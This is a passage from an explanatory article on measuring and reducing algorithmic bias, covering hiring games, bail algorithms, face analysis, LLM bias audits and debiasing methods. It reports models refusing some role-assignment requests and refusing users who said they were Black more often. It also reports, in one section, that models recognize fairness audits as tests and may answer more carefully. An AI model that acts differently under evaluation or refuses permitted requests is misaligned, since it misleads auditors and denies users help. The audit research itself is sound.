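| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched their most-recommended group's rate | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

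The percentages in the fourth row are shares of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports them as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures for applicants are higher, at 31% for Black people and 19% for Asian people.

A position counted as showing adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by chance, the researchers also applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82.

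An invented example with two jobs shows how pooling can hide a gap:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 100% |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 67% |
| Both jobs pooled | 220 of 400 (55%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 92% |

A quarter of the Black applicants applied for a job that clearly fails the rule, but the total passes because the even-handed job dilutes the gap. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In Stanford HAI's example, a tool favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs. Only four of the pymetrics positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so dilution probably hid more adverse impact than cancellation did.

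Pooling jobs can even create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 40% for another. If three quarters of Black applicants apply for the second job and three quarters of white applicants apply for the first, the pooled rates are 50% and 70%. The vendor fails the rule even though it recommends both groups at the same rate within each job.

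The disparities grew when the researchers combined race with sex. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, though part of the increase may come from comparing each group with the most successful of a larger number of groups. The EEOC does not require employers to check such combinations because it considers a procedure that is fair to each race and each sex unlikely to harm a subgroup. That assumption can fail, as in the earlier example of a lender that refused all Black men and all white women.

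The cause of the gaps is unclear. The applicants' game results did not include their race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that her guess was that behavior in the games acted as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people in poverty may approach risk differently from people who have never gone hungry. The employees whom the models were trained to recognize may also not have been diverse. Bana stressed that the study contains no causal evidence.

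Failing the four-fifths rule gives regulators a reason to investigate but does not establish unlawful discrimination. The employer can then try to show that its procedure is a valid way to choose people for the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone performed at work, so they could not tell whether the pymetrics models met that standard, or whether another model would have served employers equally well with smaller gaps between groups. The legal conclusions are also limited because the EEOC first looks at the whole process leading to a job offer, of which the games were one stage, and because many applicants lived outside the United States. Stanford HAI's statement that these tools increase racial bias goes beyond the evidence, since the study did not measure how the same employers would have screened people without the software.

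The guidelines that contain the rule are losing official support. OPM, the US government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective in January 2027. Auditors can still use the ratio as a statistic, whatever its legal status.

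### Rejection by every employer

Companies may screen applicants with the same vendor's system, so an applicant rejected by one may also be rejected by the next. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) modeled employers' choice between an accurate ranking that their competitors also use and a less accurate one of their own. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicted that more people would be turned down everywhere if employers' systems shared components. Bommasani and colleagues call it "systemic rejection" when a person is recommended for none of the positions they applied to. It can happen to people of any race or sex, so the four-fifths rule is not designed to detect it.

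Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers calculated a baseline for how often this would happen if each position's actual rejection rate stayed the same but the decisions were independent. For three positions with 40% rejection rates, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. If all three used the same model on the same game results, the figure would be 40%, because anyone rejected for one position would be rejected for all three.

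Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have got none if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with well under 0.1% by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The observed rate exceeded the researchers' more exact baseline for every number of applications they examined.

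For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies presumably used a variety of screening methods, and their rejections closely matched the baseline. For example, 58.2% of the fictitious applicants who applied twice heard from neither employer, against an expected 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may result from screening by a single vendor.

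This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline's team designed its résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics study had no measure of ability, so it could not separate this effect from that of sharing a vendor. Still, some of the overlap clearly came from the vendor, which reused each person's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

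Applying more widely would have helped. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every person got a recommendation from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions that shared applicants with their original choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

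### Outcomes that nobody observes

Error rates are harder to audit than selection rates because the decision itself determines whose outcomes are observed, a problem called selective labels. A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted, and a court never learns what the people it jailed would have done if released. If judges release Black and white defendants by different standards, the two groups of released defendants aren't comparable, and error rates calculated from them could be wrong in either direction.

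Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, got around this problem in New York City, where courts assign bail judges to cases almost at random. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release more than others. For example, one judge might release 60% of Black defendants, of whom 20% go on to commit misconduct, while a more lenient judge releases 80%, of whom 26% do. Extending the line through these two points to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 32% for all Black defendants, including those in jail. An auditor who looked only at released defendants would estimate a rate between 20% and 26%.

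The researchers did this separately for each race, using 595,186 cases decided by 268 judges. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

They then trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants, leaving out race, and set its threshold to recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the same share that judges released. By extending a second set of lines, they estimated the share of defendants who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would nevertheless release. This was 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants. Dividing by the misconduct rates gives the algorithm's false negative rates:

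- White defendants: 22.6/34.6 = 65%
- Black defendants: 21.3/43.6 = 49%

A similar calculation covers defendants who would not commit misconduct. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Before accounting for misconduct, the gap was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct explained only about a quarter of that gap. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used bail tool, favored white defendants by 6.7 points.

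Most of the 7.9-point gap came from the algorithm's greater leniency toward white defendants who would commit misconduct. Among defendants who would not, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, so a court concerned only with wrongly jailing this group would have found no clear evidence of bias. Arnold and colleagues call the average gap discrimination because their definition of discrimination is close to equalized odds. The estimated base rates differ by 9 points, so under the impossibility results some gap of this kind is hard to avoid if the scores are calibrated. The base rates also include arrests, which depend partly on policing.

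Selective labels mattered little here. An estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This may be because New York judges released most defendants, leaving few outcomes unobserved. A lender that refuses most applicants might get a much less accurate estimate from its approved loans alone, and it could use the same correction only if it assigned applications to loan officers roughly at random. Arnold and colleagues first developed the method to measure discrimination by the judges themselves.

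### Missing data on race

Audits also require knowing each person's group, which many organizations don't record. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues left these applicants out of the racial comparisons and expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, partly because they could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The rates could also be wrong if people who disclose their race score differently from people who don't. Official data may become scarcer too, since EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers.

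Auditors who have names and addresses can estimate race instead. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with data on where people live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A person with that surname in that neighborhood is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the method gives a 75% probability that they are Black.

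Mistakes in estimating applicants' race can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of white and Black applicants and approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 75%. If the auditor misclassifies a random 20% of each group as the other, the apparent approval rates will be 76% and 64%. The ratio rises to 84%, so the lender passes a test that requires at least 80%.

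Real mistakes are not random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. The method is more likely to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly white neighborhoods, who may have higher incomes than other Black applicants. The applicants it labels Black would then be poorer on average, and approved less often, than Black applicants as a whole.

When researchers have to estimate people's race, they can report a range for the disparity instead of a single figure. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, estimated the race of US taxpayers from their names and addresses, because the tax authority does not collect it. Two estimators that err in opposite directions under plausible conditions put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else, which is a large disparity even at the low end.

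### Audits of face analysis

Auditors can avoid both kinds of missing data if they can run a system on people whose group and correct result they already know. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), an early and influential audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled each by sex and skin tone, and submitted them to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, compared with under 1% of lighter-skinned men.

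The companies soon released new versions. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests that public criticism pushed the three named companies to improve, though they might have done so anyway.

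Police and border agencies mostly use face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 of these algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, and rates were especially high for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa. The gaps were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms, and several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

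In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory found large differences in error rates between groups in software that police were using to search a national database of photographs. At one threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so an audit by race alone would have missed that most of these errors affected Black women.

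## How is bias measured in large language models?

An auditor can calculate an error rate for a face-analysis product because the product does one job, but the same large language model may screen résumés for one company, answer patients' questions for another and advise a job seeker on what salary to ask for. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, call this general-purpose nature a defining characteristic of such models. An error rate requires a specific decision, a set of people and a record of the right answers, and these differ for every use. Answers also depend on the prompt, the instructions that come with a request, which each company writes for itself. A model might be even-handed about loans and biased about salaries, and averaging the two results would not accurately describe its bias in either use.

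Researchers measure bias in large language models mostly through experiments. Most of these experiments change a name or label that signals a person's group, keep the rest of the text the same, and check whether the model's answer changes. Researchers don't need to know the right answer, only that it should be the same in both versions. This is a limited test of counterfactual fairness because it doesn't change the other ways the person's life might have differed had they belonged to another group.

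### Word-association tests

Psychologists measure people's unstated associations by timing how quickly they pair words with groups. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the idea for chatbots. They give a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is:

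bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets all seven wedding words and Ben gets all seven office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of zero means no bias in either direction.

In one run of a word-association test, GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 pleasant and unpleasant words. It wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The same study tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found consistent associations for 19 of them, mostly in the stereotyped direction. Yet GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on standard bias tests.

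The word test shows that a model has absorbed an association from its training text, but not that the association affects how it treats people. The model also can't answer "neither", so a slight preference can produce an extreme score. To approximate real decisions, Bai's team had models invent two people and then assign them roles. After writing profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. The biases were weaker than in the word test, and models refused about 20% of these requests. The task still differs from real hiring, where an employer doesn't usually have two jobs to divide between two applicants.

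The associations persist in newer models, but some models show them much less when they reason, that is, when they work through a problem step by step before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on the 15 stereotypes that had produced the most consistent bias:

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
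| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause", which often appears next to words like "damage". One possible explanation is that some models, given time to reason, identify the stereotype and avoid it. If so, a lower score might not mean less bias in tasks where the stereotype is harder to spot.

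### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). An item in its style might describe a rich white man and a poor Black man leaving a shop, and ask who stole merchandise. The model can name either man or answer that there isn't enough information. The third answer is correct in the ambiguous version, where the story doesn't identify the thief. Another version adds a fact that does, such as a guard finding unpaid goods in the white man's bag. A model that relies on the stereotype will accuse the Black man in the ambiguous version. In the other version, it will make more mistakes when the added fact implicates the white man than when it implicates the Black man.

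Recent models do so well on the ambiguous items that they leave few errors from which to estimate bias. In Bai's tests, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess on 98% of these items. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) reports the same problem with six current models. When the story did contain the answer, stereotypes affected accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. Models were more accurate on items combining race with wealth when the right answer fit the stereotype, but on items combining race with gender, five of the six were more accurate when it didn't.

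A good BBQ score shows that a model doesn't guess who did something when the facts are missing. It is weak evidence of how the model would rate two qualified applicants, because a rating always requires a judgment. The questions have also been public for years, so they may be in some models' training data.

### Fourteen models screen résumés

The third kind of test, the correspondence audit, most closely resembles a real decision. Economists developed it to study human employers. The researcher submits matched applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, usually the name. For example, a model might receive the same résumé twice, once with the name Greg and once with the name Jamal.

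*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports such an audit of 14 models, run in June 2026. The researchers created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs that get different answers contribute to the gap in interview rates. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered "yes" to only the white-coded name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-coded name in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of white-coded names.

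None of the later models favored white-coded names or men to a statistically significant degree. The table gives gaps in percentage points, and "none" means the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favors white | 1.92, favors men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | None |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 0.53, favors women |
| GPT-oss-120b | None | 0.68, favors women |
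| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 5.80, favors women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, favors Black | None |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40, favors Black | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61, favors Black | 1.85, favors women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favors Black | 0.18, favors women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70, favors Black | 0.41, favors women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favors Black | 2.12, favors women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04, favors Black | 0.63, favors women |
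| GLM-5.1 | 1.60, favors Black | 0.67, favors women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01, favors Black | 0.84, favors women |

The smallest race gaps (Gemini and Grok) and the smallest gender gap (Gemma) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training overcorrected an older bias and has since moved toward neutrality. This explanation fits the OpenAI models, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not examine any company's training methods.

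Most of the gaps are small by the four-fifths threshold regulators use. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 42% of candidates, so its 3-point gap means it accepted roughly 40% of candidates with white-coded names and 43% of those with Black-coded names. Its impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is about 93%. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception. It accepted about a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap means it accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 79%, just below the 80% threshold.

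The setting was artificial in ways that could hide or exaggerate bias. The candidates were invented, and the model received each employer's name, job title, location and posting date but no description of the work. Some acceptance rates are also odd. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so it screened out few, and GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% in the race test but 45% in the gender test, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

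A one-word answer also hides any shift in the model's assessment that is too small to change that answer. In the résumé audit *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If losing three qualifications doesn't change the answer, a slight preference for some names probably won't either.

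### What a finding of no bias can rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the bias a model shows depends on the form of the question. Martin Lukk's earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favored minority claimants when rating claims one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking claims side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field they took 12 profiles and gave each one 40 different names. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles.

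The reversal did not appear. The team had planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and of women with men, for each field and each form of question. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, about half their advantage in the aid benchmark. Shortlisting rates for the two groups were within about half a percentage point of each other.

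A study can also find no bias because it is too small or its method is faulty, so the researchers tested their own audit. They planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether the audit would detect them. It detected the larger ones, measuring a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, so it can miss small biases.

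The study also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap as large as a margin chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they rule out a gap of zero. The margins were the disparities from the aid benchmark, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. In hiring, the data put any advantage for Black names below 0.084 points and any ranking penalty below 0.052 positions, though the ranking result came only after the team had seen its first results and added 12,000 ranked profiles. For rankings in lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty as large as the benchmark's could still exist there.

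A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic cue. Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found much stronger effects in the opposite direction. All four of their models were more likely to pick the better of two résumés when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that ranks applicants with such a model should shuffle the order and repeat the ranking.

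### When models recognize the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models, in a separate session, what each request had been for. When a request contained four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models described it in their own words as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all four applicants equal every time.

An audit is less informative when a model recognizes it as a test, because the model may answer more carefully than when it screens real applicants. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties aren't clear evidence of such caution about race. Nearly identical applications are easy to recognize as a test, but they also deserve equal ranks, and the study can't show which of these caused the ties.

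To get usable rankings, the researchers disguised the audit by giving the four applicants different qualifications and rotating the names across many lists. Unprompted, models then identified the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time. When a multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness" as an option, they chose it for 70% of disguised lists but also for 74% of lists with no demographic contrast, so the question had evidently suggested the answer.

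Models given one application at a time never produced an unprompted remark that it was a fairness test. This is mildly reassuring about the results of Gao's audit, which also showed candidates one at a time.

### Dialect and other indirect cues

Dialect may matter more than names or stated identities as a cue for bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes an influential 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. When a prompt mentioned that someone was African American, models such as GPT-4 responded with mostly positive stereotypes. When the prompt instead contained text in African American English, the same models judged the writer negatively. Models also suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect. Training had apparently taught the models to be careful about race when someone mentions it, but not about a dialect associated with it.

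Tests from 2026 suggest that dialect still affects bias in language models, though their results differ on how. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) gave models tweets with the same meaning in standard and African American English. The models attached different stereotyped traits to the two versions, and the gap was larger when the prompt included both. Naming the dialects made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann's results would suggest.

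Haq and Saldías sent more than 24,000 requests to two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and found that dialect could even help a user. Users who said they were Black got more refusals, while users who wrote in dialect got almost none. The answers to dialect users were also closer to the reference text, but more negative about subjects such as politics and religion. These results are compatible with Hofmann's because they measure how well a model serves a user, rather than what it concludes about the user's character or job prospects. The dialect came from a single invented sentence that began "Yo, I'ma need some help", which few people would type to a chatbot.

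### Why the studies disagree

An audit's result can depend on which cue it uses to signal a user's demographic group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signaled race by first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and kind of advice, at least one cue showed a gap favoring Black users while another showed a gap favoring white users. In 32% of cases, an audit with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group was favored.

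Part of the reason is that the cues differ in strength. When Tonneau's team asked GPT-5.2 to guess a user's race, it identified 99% of users whose prompts stated that they were Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with distinctively Black first names, depending on the list of names. If a name audit finds no bias, the model may therefore have mostly failed to infer race from the names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they didn't measure this.

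Cues such as dialect also carry information other than race. One of the smaller models, OLMo 2, never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. The grammar itself probably caused the change. Dialect can therefore act as a proxy for race even when a model does not infer race.

The choice of output matters too. In another November résumé audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version got the higher estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in more than names, since they might describe men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example.

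The team tested these influences separately, using 300 résumés and four of the models. With the descriptions held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, and in one of the four in the expert role. Stereotypically male descriptions raised it in every case. In the recruiter role, a male name and pronouns raised DeepSeek's estimate by about 1.5%. Yet in Gao's audit, a DeepSeek model gave women more interviews. The two studies may have used different versions, but a model could plausibly favor women for interviews and men for pay, in which case an audit of only one of these decisions would miss the other bias.

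Random variation can also look like bias. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so an audit needs a noise floor, a measure of how often answers change when the prompt doesn't. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 12% of Gao's pairs, but these split almost evenly, with 1,382 favoring the white-coded name and 1,421 the Black-coded one. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference on average between surnames from India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 for "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected group, and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy", whose surname isn't. Other pairs favored the protected surname, so someone who tested only one pair could have reported a large bias in either direction.

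Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied these precautions in a medical audit. They used several names per group, compared each patient with a white man who had the same symptoms, and measured how much answers varied on their own. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results were less precise for opioid prescriptions, where the smaller study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings affected answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, the share of answers that recommended the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

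## How can bias be reduced in predictive models, and at what cost?

Once an audit finds a gap between groups, a developer can change the data before training, change what the model optimizes during training, or change its decisions afterward. Each approach can narrow a chosen gap, but they differ in who ends up worse off and in whether the model's user must know each person's group.

### Better data and a better target

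The best corrections make a model more accurate for the group on which it performed poorly. Adding pictures of women improved the smile detector described earlier, and training the health-care algorithm to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it scored highest.

Adding new inputs can also reduce bias. The lending model wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who repay. If adding rent records allowed the model to correctly classify 8 of those 10 as reliable, group A's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 4%, and nobody in group B would be worse off. But someone has to collect the records, and sometimes none exist, as with undiscovered crimes.

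### Reweighing

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders developed, keeps the existing records but changes how much each one counts in training. Each record gets the weight:

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records the combination would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. In the lending example, half of the 200 borrowers are in group A and 35% of all borrowers defaulted. If the two were unrelated, group A's defaulters would make up 17.5% of the records. They actually make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.175/0.25 = 0.7.

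| | Borrowers | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, defaulted | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Group A, repaid | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| Group B, defaulted | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| Group B, repaid | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

Both groups now have a weighted default rate of 35%, but this doesn't guarantee equal refusal rates. If the model's only input were a ZIP code that separated the two groups perfectly, ordinary training would give group A a score of 50% and group B a score of 20%, and reweighing would change both to 35%. If the only input were instead whether a borrower had missed a payment before, and the people who had were exactly those the original model flagged, ordinary training would score them at 80% and everyone else at 11%. Reweighing would change these scores only to 78% and 11%, so a lender with a 20% threshold would still refuse 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

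Reweighing therefore removes the part of an input's predictive value that comes from its correlation with group, but keeps most of the part that helps predict risk within a group. This fits the experiments in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), where reweighing reduced accuracy only slightly but often left a substantial gap in flagging rates. Reweighing can also make scores poorly calibrated. In the ZIP code example, a score of 35% is too low for group A and too high for group B.

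### Purging the inputs

Reweighing removes the whole link between group and outcome from the training data, even if one group does default more often. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) try to remove only the group differences that are unrelated to the outcome. They study the same New York bail system as in their earlier audit, and count a model as discriminatory if Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct get different scores on average.

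Their method is for models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In such a model, the racial gap in scores is also a sum:

gap in scores = sum over inputs of (weight of the input × gap in the input)

The gap in each input is the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants with the same potential have a prior felony conviction, perhaps because of past bias in policing. If a conviction adds 20 points to the risk score, this input raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. The method codes a conviction as 1 and no conviction as 0, then subtracts 0.1 from every Black defendant's value. It adjusts the other inputs the same way and trains the model on the adjusted values. A cruder version of purging subtracts the entire racial difference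 in each input, including any part associated with a real difference in misconduct. This version usually fails this test.

The calculation depends on the misconduct potential of all defendants, including those in jail. The researchers estimated the averages they needed by comparing judges, as they had in their audit.

An ordinary model, trained on released defendants with 12 common inputs, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. Arnold and colleagues' new model removed this gap and had a 12.1% lower average squared error, which they call a "free lunch". The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes of defendants whom judges had jailed. The ordinary model was less accurate for these riskier people because it had learned only from released defendants. The correction cut the error by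 about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Purging the inputs then closed the gap but slightly increased the error. A court whose model already accounted for jailed defendants would therefore lose a little accuracy by removing the bias.

A simpler fix, subtracting the average gap from each Black defendant's finished score, was about as accurate. Either way, the court must use the defendant's race, which may be unlawful. Misconduct also includes new arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily, the method will treat that difference as a real difference in behavior.

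### Putting a price on the gap during training

Agarwal and colleagues build the fairness condition into the training itself. For demographic parity, their method looks for the most accurate model whose flagging rate in each group is within a tolerance ε of the overall rate:

minimize the error rate, subject to |P(*F* = 1 | *G* = *g*) − P(*F* = 1)| ≤ ε for every group *g*

Standard learning software can't enforce such a limit, but much of it can treat some mistakes as more costly than others. The method therefore turns the limit into charges and repeats a cycle:

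1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Compare each group's flagging rate with the overall rate.
3. Raise the charge for flagging people in a group that the model flags too often, and lower it for a group that it flags too rarely.
4. Train again with the new charges, and return to step 2.

The cycle stops when neither a different model nor different penalties would improve the result by more than a small amount. For each applicant, the final system picks one model at random from all those trained along the way and uses its output.

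In the lending example, suppose the model can see each borrower's group and gives the calibrated scores used earlier, which are 80% for the people it flags, 20% for the rest of group A and 5% for the rest of group B. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, flagging a group A borrower with an 80% risk has an expected loss of 0.2, and not flagging them has an expected loss of 0.8. The method adds a penalty for flagging anyone in group A and subtracts the same amount for flagging anyone in group B. Nothing changes until the penalty reaches 0.6, when both choices have a loss of 0.8. Just above that point the model flags nobody in group A, and just below it the model flags all 50 high-risk borrowers. The cycle switches between these two results, and the final lottery flags each of the 50 with a probability of 40%. On average it flags 20 people in each group, so demographic parity holds. Accuracy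 falls from 86% to 77%.

Parity here comes from lending to 30 more people in group A, of whom 24 would default. The lender's actual costs are $1,000 for refusing a good borrower and $4,000 for a default. At those costs, approving a group A borrower with an 80% risk of default loses $3,000 on average, while refusing a group B borrower with a 5% risk loses only $750. If the method used these costs, it would instead reach parity by refusing 30 more people in group B and leaving group A as it was. The cost a developer assigns to each kind of mistake can therefore determine whether a fairness rule helps one group or hurts the other.

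The same method works for equalized odds, but not for calibration or predictive parity, because those two conditions concern the people who received a certain score or flag, and that set of people changes whenever the model changes. The method's guarantee is also weaker for small groups. The margin of error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a group with a hundredth as many records has a margin ten times as wide.

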